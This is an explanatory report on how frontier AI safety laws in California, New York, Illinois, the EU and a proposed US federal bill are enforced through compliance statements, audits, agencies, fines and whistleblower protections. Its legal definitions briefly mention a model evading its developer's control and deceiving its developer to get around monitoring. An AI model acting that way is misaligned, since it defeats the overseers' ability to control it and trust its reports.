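# Enforcing frontier AI rules: statements of compliance, third-party audits and oversight agencies

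## What rules are these tools meant to enforce?

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such laws, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal one. The American laws deal with a narrow set of very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They mostly require each company to publish a plan for preventing those harms and to follow it.

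Enforcing a rule requires someone to check whether the company followed it and to act if it did not. Proposals for doing this often include three tools. A statement of compliance is a company's formal declaration that it meets a legal requirement, usually signed by a senior officer. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. An oversight agency is a public body with its own staff that supervises developers.

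### Who and what the laws cover

The three state laws share most of their definitions almost word for word, so one set of terms can cover all three. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as using one core template.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The number dates back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals. The European Union applies its heavier duties to models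 trained with 10^25 operations or more, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so some duties can begin before the model exists. Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which in all three states are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

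It is harder for outsiders to tell which developers exceed the computing thresholds than the definitions suggest. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but this seems to take the estimates too literally. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so a count based on outside estimates is probably a minimum. California's legislators seem to have anticipated this difficulty. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),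 an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation).

Catastrophic risk also has a legal meaning with numbers in it. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
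- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere and lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also leaves out discrimination, job losses and everyday consumer harms. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, so a developer that sells in both markets has more risks to manage under European law.

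### What developers have to do

The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. (The statutes call it a "frontier AI framework".) CSIS found four duties in all nine of the regimes it compared: adopting a framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. Security measures appeared in nearly all of them and incident reporting in many. In the state laws, the duties look like this:

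- A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It has to review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.
- It must say in the framework what thresholds it uses to decide that a model could be dangerous, what protective measures it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. With each new release it publishes a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments and their results.
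- Any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state. California allows 15 days from discovery. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote New York's law, gives 72 hours, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours everywhere.
- A large developer must describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies them has, in effect, copied the model.

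The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations.

Most of these rules depend on the developer's own framework. No state prescribes which tests a developer must run or what result should stop a release. The developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, and the law then requires it to follow them. Even the duty to protect model weights mainly requires the developer to describe its security practices and do what it described.

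There is a reasonable case for this approach, because the technology changes faster than statutes do and the leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. California's legislature said as much in its findings for SB 53, adding that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or inadequate to protect the public. The drawback is that a company that promises little can be held to little. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support a minimum common denominator, which is about right.

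### Standard, checker, consequence

Any scheme for enforcing these duties has to specify what standard applies, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. Choosing a tool, such as audits or an agency, usually doesn't settle all three, though people often argue as though it did.

The main choice of standard is between compliance (whether a developer did what its framework promised) and adequacy (whether what it promised was good enough). A checker can assess compliance mostly from records, but assessing adequacy requires a view about how much risk is acceptable, and there is no settled method for forming one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill, includes a version of both. It provides for a yearly compliance audit of large developers and, for the very largest, a judgement on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

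The simplest arrangement is for a company to check its own compliance. Its staff run the tests and its managers review the records. They know the models better than anyone else, but they work for the company whose release depends on the results. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code of practice, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". A signed statement of compliance is still a self-check, but it makes a named person answerable for the result.

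In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer check its compliance. In Illinois, the auditor and developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, the fee cannot depend on the findings, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor has no power beyond reporting its findings.

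In a government inspection, a statute lets an official demand records or access whether or not the company agrees, and the findings can lead directly to an order or a fine. Testing that a government body does by voluntary agreement is not an inspection in this sense. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but a company that never signed one has no duty to take part.

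CAISI's tests are also evaluations, which measure what a model can do or how it behaves, whereas an audit examines the developer. If a company skipped half its promised tests and released a model that turned out to be harmless, a good audit of the company would find the skipped tests even though a good evaluation of the model would find nothing wrong.

The consequences of a breach range from bad publicity to an order to withdraw a model. In California, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The body that checks compliance is often separate from the one that imposes the consequence, so the link between them matters a great deal. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a licensed private assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order (Lori Trahan's office,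 *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

| Tool | What standard applies? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of compliance | Whatever requirement the statement names, often the developer's own framework | The company, with a senior officer's signature | Nothing automatic, but a false statement can be an offence in its own right |
| Third-party audit | The framework, the statute or an outside standard, depending on the law | An outside body, which the developer usually pays | A report, which others must act on |
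| Oversight agency | The statute, and any rules the agency has power to write | Public officials, or private assessors under their supervision | Fines or orders, if the legislature has granted those powers |

A legislature can combine these tools, and some combinations are close to necessary. An audit has little force if no official reads it, and an agency without auditors needs its own technical staff.

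### An invented example

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company that counts as a large frontier developer, promises in its framework to test each new model before release for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. After a rival announces a launch, Larkfield moves its own release forward and puts the new model out before finishing the test, but nobody gets hurt.

Larkfield has still broken California's law, since failing to comply with one's own framework is itself a violation. But the state may well never hear of it, because an unfinished test is not a critical safety incident that Larkfield would have to report. That term covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control or theft of model weights that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

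The transparency report is harder for Larkfield to handle, because it has to summarise its risk assessments and their results. A frank summary would reveal the lapse, and describing the test as complete would be a second violation. A vague paragraph about testing "in line with our framework" might also be misleading, but an outside reader would have little reason to doubt it. An employee on the testing team could go to the attorney general, and California law protects people in that position, but enforcement would then depend on one person's willingness to come forward.

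An officer who had to sign a statement that Larkfield had followed its framework would have a personal reason to ask for the test results before signing. An auditor with access to the files could compare the release date with the date on the test report. An agency could demand the results and, if it had the power, order Larkfield to finish the test or withdraw the model.

This case is fairly easy because Larkfield made a specific promise. If it had promised only to "consider biological risks as appropriate", the same release might not have broken that promise, and Larkfield would have passed a check of compliance alone.

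### How the laws developed

- In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, under which a developer would need official approval before acting.
- In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors and required a way to shut models down, and then convened a working group to craft a new policy framework, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts in *SB 53* (2025).
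- On September 29, 2025 California enacted the lighter SB 53, which centres on published frameworks and incident reports.
- In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).
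- On July 6, 2026 Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the first state law to mandate independent audits in this field.
- On July 23, 2026 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), presents as part of a broader package called the Great American AI Act, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees the same day.
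- In August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, a year after those duties began to apply.

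## Which penalties and orders could back the rules?

When a developer breaks a safety rule, governments can respond with, roughly from weakest to strongest, publicity, fines, court injunctions, liability to victims, emergency orders, and the refusal or withdrawal of a licence. The three state laws rely mostly on publicity and fines, and the fines are tiny compared with what the leading developers earn.

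### Publicity

Publicity doesn't require anyone to prove anything. Developers have to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, and any reader who notices a broken promise can point it out, possibly before the breach has hurt anyone. But the developer writes the documents, so readers may never learn of a lapse like the one at Larkfield, the invented company that released a model before finishing a promised biological weapons test.

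California's officials will add little to this. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on warnings from employees. But the text of SB 53 in AGORA requires both to anonymise and aggregate the information, and it exempts the original reports from the state's public records law. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed more disclosure. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner could have published an employee's complaint, with confidential material removed, if they thought this served the public interest.

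### Fines

The attorney general has to sue to collect the main fines under the state laws. In California, the state must show that a large developer did one of four things: failed to publish or send a required document, made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, failed to report an incident, or broke its own framework. It doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. The penalty section doesn't mention intent either, though the good-faith exception for statements still applies. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) lists the same four grounds, and the Illinois General Assembly added a fifth, failing to have the yearly audit. In all three states, the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

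In the European Union, the Commission can impose the fine itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 101* (2026), it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give the provider a chance to respond to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model; 30% for later violations | The violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety |
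| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Any of the four breaches above |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four breaches |
| Illinois act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four breaches, or a missing audit |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 discussion draft) | $1 million per violation per day | Breach of the transparency duties |
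| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach |

SB 1047 had the largest fines of the American proposals, but they were hard to impose. Its main definition covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been over $10 million for these models, and $100 million for a billion-dollar training run. Larkfield would probably have avoided a fine unless the attorney general could show that its half-tested model was an imminent threat. SB 53's fines are far smaller but can apply to a breach that has not yet hurt anyone.

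The state penalties fell as the bills moved towards enactment. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a cut in SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and that the 2026 amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* quotes the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, who conceded at the signing of the Illinois act that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

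How much these caps limit total fines depends on what counts as one violation. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy professionals' association IAPP reads the state laws as capping total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million (*A view from DC*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day, so several violations could add up within a single day. The second reading seems closer to the texts, which cap the fine per violation and set no overall maximum. A court would have to decide whether six skipped tests would be six violations.

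### Court injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court can issue one before any harm occurs. It would suit Larkfield's case well, since a judge could order the company to finish the test or withdraw the model until it had. For an urgent order, an American court normally requires evidence that the state is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money couldn't repair. Such harm could be difficult to show when the main evidence is that a test result is missing.

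SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek injunctions, and the original RAISE Act had a similar clause, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026) shows. The penalty sections in New York's amended law and in California's and Illinois's frontier laws have no such clause. California and Illinois preserve remedies under other laws, so an attorney general could look for a legal basis there. The federal draft would let both federal and state attorneys general seek injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

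### Liability to victims

People can sue for compensation only after they have been harmed. In an ordinary negligence case, they have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss.

None of the state laws creates a new right for victims to sue. New York and Illinois expressly rule one out for violations of their acts, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalties. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* (2026) criticises the Illinois act for giving injured people no legal avenue. The act itself provides none, but it preserves existing rights and remedies, so a victim can still bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. The federal draft would keep those claims too, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), though it would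 protect licensed auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited.

The rules can still help a victim indirectly, because a developer's published framework is evidence of what the developer thought careful conduct required. Under SB 1047, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol and how both compared with those of similar developers. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability onto customers, and let courts disregard corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid paying.

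Victims would probably struggle most to prove causation. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a weapon, the developer will say that the terrorist caused the deaths, and New York's act expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible. Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* describes a federal proposal that would instead make both parties jointly liable if both contributed to a harm. A victim could then normally collect the full amount from whichever could pay.

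Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose Larkfield is worth $100 billion and runs a small risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its shareholders would lose at most $100 billion, so they have a financial reason to consider only a tenth of the damage. Liability therefore protects least against the largest harms, the ones these laws were written to prevent.

### Emergency orders and licences

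An emergency order comes from an official rather than a judge, so it can be faster than an injunction. The official typically has to find an imminent danger, and the order is meant to take effect before the harm happens. None of the three states' penalty sections provides for such an order. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce this power. Under the discussion draft that preceded the bill, auditors would have had to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the attorney general, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The attorney general could then have gone to court, which is a slower process.

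Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, ordering the developer to shut the model down doesn't reach the other copies. The "full shutdown" capability that SB 1047 would have required covered only training runs and the copies that the developer controlled. A mistaken order would also be expensive. Taking all of a leading developer's models offline could cost it well over $100 million a day in sales, so an official with weak evidence might reasonably hesitate.

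Licensing reverses the burden of proof. With the other sanctions, someone has to show that the developer did wrong or that its model is dangerous. Under a licensing rule, the developer has to satisfy the licensing body before it acts, and it doesn't get the licence if the evidence is unclear. The body can refuse a licence before any harm occurs, or withdraw one before or after harm. Withdrawal is more drastic because businesses may already depend on the model, and developers may doubt that an official would go through with it.

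No American law or leading proposal gives an agency a veto over the release of a model. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state would have had to challenge that judgement in court. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the federal draft, which would license auditors, gives no agency a veto either.

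From January 1, 2027, a large developer in Illinois may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, not whether the model is safe. The state's emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, after notice and a hearing and without going to court.

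### How large does a fine have to be?

A company that cares only about money will compare what it gains from a breach with what it expects to pay. If the gain is G, the fine is F and the probability that the state detects and proves the breach is p, then the expected cost of the breach is p × F. The fine deters only if

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p.

Suppose Larkfield makes an extra $20 million by releasing its model early, and there is a one in ten chance that the state finds out and wins its case. The fine would have to be more than $200 million to make early release unprofitable on average. With California's maximum of $1 million, the expected cost is only $100,000, which leaves Larkfield with an expected gain of $19.9 million. Better detection alone can't remove the incentive, because a $1 million fine is less than the $20 million gain even if the fine is certain.

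A gain of that size is small for a leading developer. Anthropic earned revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $185 million a day. The table compares four fines with that revenue and with Larkfield's $20 million gain.

| Fine | Amount | Time Anthropic would take to earn it | Chance of detection needed to deter a $20 million gain |
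|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum fine in California | $1 million | 8 minutes | Not even certainty is enough |
| One maximum repeat fine in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 23 minutes | Not even certainty is enough |
| Federal draft's daily fine, for 30 days | $30 million | 4 hours | More than 67% |
| 3% of annual turnover, taking four such quarters | $2.04 billion | 11 days | More than about 1% |

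Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. A $1 million fine would have increased the loss by less than 0.2%.

The European figure needs correcting because the AI Act bases its maximum fine on turnover in the *preceding* financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If the rest of 2025 was similar, 3% of that year's turnover would be about $170 million, and the chance of detection would have to be about 12% to deter a $20 million gain. This is still a far stronger deterrent than the state fines, but the maximum fine for a very fast-growing company can be many times too small for its current size.

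Unlike the other penalties, the daily fine gives Larkfield a good reason to end a breach quickly but a much weaker reason not to commit it. If Larkfield finished its test after five days, it would owe at most $5 million for that violation. Daily fines work best for breaches that a developer can fix, such as a missing report. If a test is only useful before release, most of the damage may be done by the time the fines begin.

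All of this assumes that courts impose the maximum penalty, which they may rarely do when the amount depends on severity. The calculation also leaves out managers who would obey the law anyway, and there are surely some. But a legislature needs penalties most for the companies that wouldn't.

### Whistleblowers as a source of detection

For a breach like Larkfield's, p depends largely on employees. A skipped test leaves few traces outside the company, but several employees will usually know about it. California's law protects them when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers,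 except any director or officer the employee has accused.

Under California's law, an employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The employee has to show only that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief quickly, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The law provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers, but not to stop the releases they warn about.

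The main weakness of SB 53's specific whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across Larkfield's unfinished test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of violations. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, but legislators dropped contractors from SB 53. Illinois adopted California's approach, and New York's act has no whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

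The federal draft would protect all employees and independent contractors, and offer reinstatement and double back pay. It is narrower than California's law in two ways. It protects reports of violations of federal law, so someone who reported a serious danger that broke no rule might not be protected. The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that the draft doesn't require an internal channel for anonymous reports.

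Protecting whistleblowers raises p, the chance of being caught, but this adds little to the expected fine when the maximum fine is low. If better protection raised Larkfield's p from 10% to 50%, its expected fine under California's $1 million maximum would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, still far less than its $20 million gain. With a $100 million maximum, the expected fine would rise from $10 million to $50 million, which is enough to change the decision.

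### Do other losses deter more than fines?

One reply to these numbers is that developers fear other consequences, not fines. A company that breaks its safety promises may lose customers and government contracts, and if it is sued, it may have to hand over embarrassing internal documents in discovery. Steptoe, for instance, lists loss of public goodwill as a risk of breaking California's law.

The reply is convincing if we consider only the size of the loss. If a company of Anthropic's size lost 1% of a year's sales because of a public finding that it had broken the law, it would lose about $680 million, or 680 times California's maximum fine. That would be enough to deter Larkfield if the chance of detection were one in ten.

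But like a fine, these losses depend on somebody finding out, and a company's reputation suffers only if the public does. If an employee tells California's attorney general about a skipped test, the report stays confidential and the annual summary leaves out the company's name. Customers may also not care much. They have obvious reasons to leave a supplier that leaks their data, but skipping a test for biological weapons risks endangers strangers without making the product worse for customers.

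Discovery requires a lawsuit, and if nobody has been hurt, the attorney general may be the only one able to bring one under these acts. If a suit does go ahead, discovery could be powerful. California and Illinois require developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so the plaintiff would have records to request. One drawback is that the prospect of discovery could make managers more careful about what they write down.

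Losing government contracts could hurt a developer badly, but none of the state penalty sections makes it a consequence of a breach. Officials would have to choose to end the contracts, and a department that relies on a developer's model has reasons not to.

Reputation and lawsuits probably deter developers more than the state fines, at least for breaches that are likely to become public. This is partly a reason to enforce the rules, because a court finding that a developer broke its own safety framework would be more credible than a critic's accusation and could do the developer far more damage than the $1 million fine that came with it. Reputation does much less to deter breaches that stay hidden. For those, the chance of detection matters more than any of the penalties.

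### Enforcement under the state laws

Of the three states, only California could have brought a case under its frontier AI law by early December 2026. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, while the New York and Illinois acts take effect a year later. In Illinois, the duties to publish and follow a framework and to have a yearly audit don't begin until January 1, 2028, so the most important violations can't happen there before then.

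California's first official reports are due at the start of 2027 and will cover incidents and warnings from employees, but the law doesn't require them to include the attorney general's response. The public would normally learn of a lawsuit, but might never learn of an inquiry that ended with a private warning.

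## What does a signed statement of compliance add?

Larkfield's skipped test stays hidden partly because nobody has to declare whether the company kept its promises. With a statement of compliance, a named officer has to make that declaration. California's SB 1047 would have required one every year. SB 53, the lighter law that California enacted instead, does not, and neither does New York's RAISE Act.

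### How a signature changes behaviour

An officer who has to sign a statement will usually want to know whether it is true. Larkfield's chief technology officer would ask the head of testing for written confirmation, and the head of testing would ask the biologists, who know that the test is unfinished. The signature also makes clear who is responsible for the claim. Without one, the blame for a skipped test can be spread among the testers, the managers who set the launch date and the executives who never asked about the test.

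If the officer signs anyway, Larkfield has made a false statement on top of its original breach. The falsehood may be easier to prove than the breach, because the state can compare the dated statement with the dates in the test records. It is harder to prove that the officer knew the statement was false, which criminal penalties usually require.

If the officer who signs is personally liable, a much smaller penalty can deter a false statement. As with fines on companies, if an officer gains b by signing falsely and loses L with probability p, the penalty deters when p × L > b. If Larkfield's early release would earn the officer a $200,000 bonus and the chance of detection is one in ten, a personal loss of more than $2 million is enough, while a fine on the company would have to exceed $200 million. A prison sentence or a ruined career would cost most technology executives more than $2 million.

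But b also includes whatever the officer would lose by refusing. If Larkfield would fire an officer who refused, and the officer would forfeit $5 million in shares, the personal loss has to exceed $52 million. This problem is realistic, because employees of leading AI companies often hold a lot of shares. It is one reason a signature works better alongside protection for people who refuse to sign.

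### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final version that Governor Newsom vetoed, required a statement of compliance signed by the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior. The developer had to submit one within 30 days of first releasing a model or first using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, then every year while the model stayed in use. The statement covered compliance with all the bill's main safety duties, including assessing risks before release and following the developer's own safety protocol.

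Versions of SB 1047 differed a good deal in how they treated a false statement. One draft, apparently an early one, required a yearly certification, and the official summary of that requirement did not mention perjury. By June 5, 2024, the bill required the certification to be made under penalty of perjury, which in California carries up to four years in prison. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the penalty of perjury. Nathan Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill.

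| | Draft of June 5, 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Certification of compliance | Statement of compliance |
| Recipient | A new Frontier Model Division, which would review the certifications and publish summarised findings | The attorney general |
| Standard for the developer's safety measures | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Contents | The model's dangerous capabilities and test results; the risk that following the protocol would not be enough | Much the same, plus how the signing officer verified compliance |
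| Penalty for a false statement | Perjury | None specific to the statement |

ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* described the August change as replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, which makes the final bill sound stricter than it was. The bill's main fine required harm or an imminent threat, so Larkfield would probably not have been fined under that clause for a false statement about a skipped test. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction or a declaration that the company had broken the law, and Calvin noted that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would apply.

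The final bill was better than the June draft in one respect. The signing officer had to describe the materials they had reviewed and the testing behind the statement, and give contact details for any outsiders they had relied on. An officer who had checked nothing would have had to admit it or make up a second lie. But the duty to review the documents disappeared along with the Frontier Model Division. Calvin's list of the responsibilities that passed to another agency doesn't include reading the statements, so they might have sat in a file until something went wrong. (The bill also had a yearly audit and an oversight board, which could have caught some false statements.)

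### How bans on false statements differ

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on published frameworks and a ban on lying about them. SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen explains that for large developers, the ban also covers statements about compliance with their own frameworks. The amended RAISE Act follows the same pattern.

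This ban is broader than a duty to sign one document, since it can cover a blog post or an interview, and no one has to identify a responsible officer for it to apply. But a company can often avoid it by saying nothing. Larkfield has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, but no rule requires it to declare that it finished every test it promised.

California does require some reports that outsiders never see. Large developers must send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A misleading report could break the law, but again no officer has to sign it.

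Failing to follow a framework is already a violation in both states, so requiring a signed statement would add little to a company's liability. It would mostly raise the chance that someone inside the company discovers a breach, and make it harder to claim afterwards that a false statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### Company accounts, cybersecurity and product safety

Legislators and regulators have used signed declarations elsewhere for decades. These three are the most useful comparisons.

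| Model | Who signs? | What do they declare? | What happens if it is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | That the company's quarterly or annual report is accurate and fairly presented | Civil penalties, or up to 20 years in prison for a wilful false certification |
| New York financial regulator's cybersecurity rule (2017) | Since 2023, the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer | That the company materially complied during the past year, or where it did not | Regulatory penalties on the company |
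| EU declaration of conformity | A person authorised by the manufacturer | That a product meets the EU laws that apply to it | National penalties, and orders to correct, withdraw or recall the product |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, its financial report contains no materially untrue statement. They also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud involving management. Section 906 requires a second certification, backed by criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the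 officer acted wilfully. Officers commonly protect themselves by having the managers below them sign certifications of their own, so managers well below the top have to answer similar questions.

The prosecutions over fraud at HealthSouth, a hospital company that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, were an early test of these penalties. Weston Smith, a former chief financial officer, pleaded guilty to charges that included certifying a false report and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed, but he argued that subordinates had deceived him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five former finance chiefs testified for the prosecution.

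New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, asks companies for a declaration about specific security measures, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Companies must keep the supporting records for five years. Since 2023, a company that fell short can file an acknowledgement of noncompliance, listing the requirements it missed and when it will meet them. This is a good idea that a frontier AI law could copy, because an officer who finds a breach can then sign a truthful statement.

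In 2021 the department announced a $3 million settlement with National Securities Corporation, which had certified compliance for 2019 without fully implementing multi-factor authentication. The settlement also covered a failure to report two security breaches. The department found the false certification while investigating attacks on the company. The certification had not prevented the lapse, and nobody seems to have checked it until after the attacks.

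The EU's declaration of conformity applies to products from toys to industrial machinery. A manufacturer assesses the product, compiles a technical file, signs the declaration and attaches the CE mark. By signing, it takes legal responsibility for the product. For ordinary electrical equipment, it can do all this without an outside inspector, but it must keep the file for ten years and give it to the authorities on request. The EU's AI Act requires such a declaration for high-risk AI systems, such as some recruitment software, but not for general-purpose models as such. Declarations of conformity depend heavily on agreed technical standards. A manufacturer that follows the official standard for a plug can presume that the plug meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Frontier AI has no comparable standards yet.

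### Does certification make companies more honest?

There is little evidence, and most of it is about investors. In June 2002, just before Sarbanes-Oxley, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared share prices around the certifications with their expected levels and found no significant reaction, whether or not a company certified.

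*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies under the same order. Share prices of the banks that certified before the deadline rose significantly more than expected. One plausible explanation is that outsiders find it hard to judge what a bank's loans are worth, so they learn more from a sworn statement. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to assess, which makes the banks the better comparison. But both studies measured what investors learned from a signature, not whether officers checked more carefully before signing.

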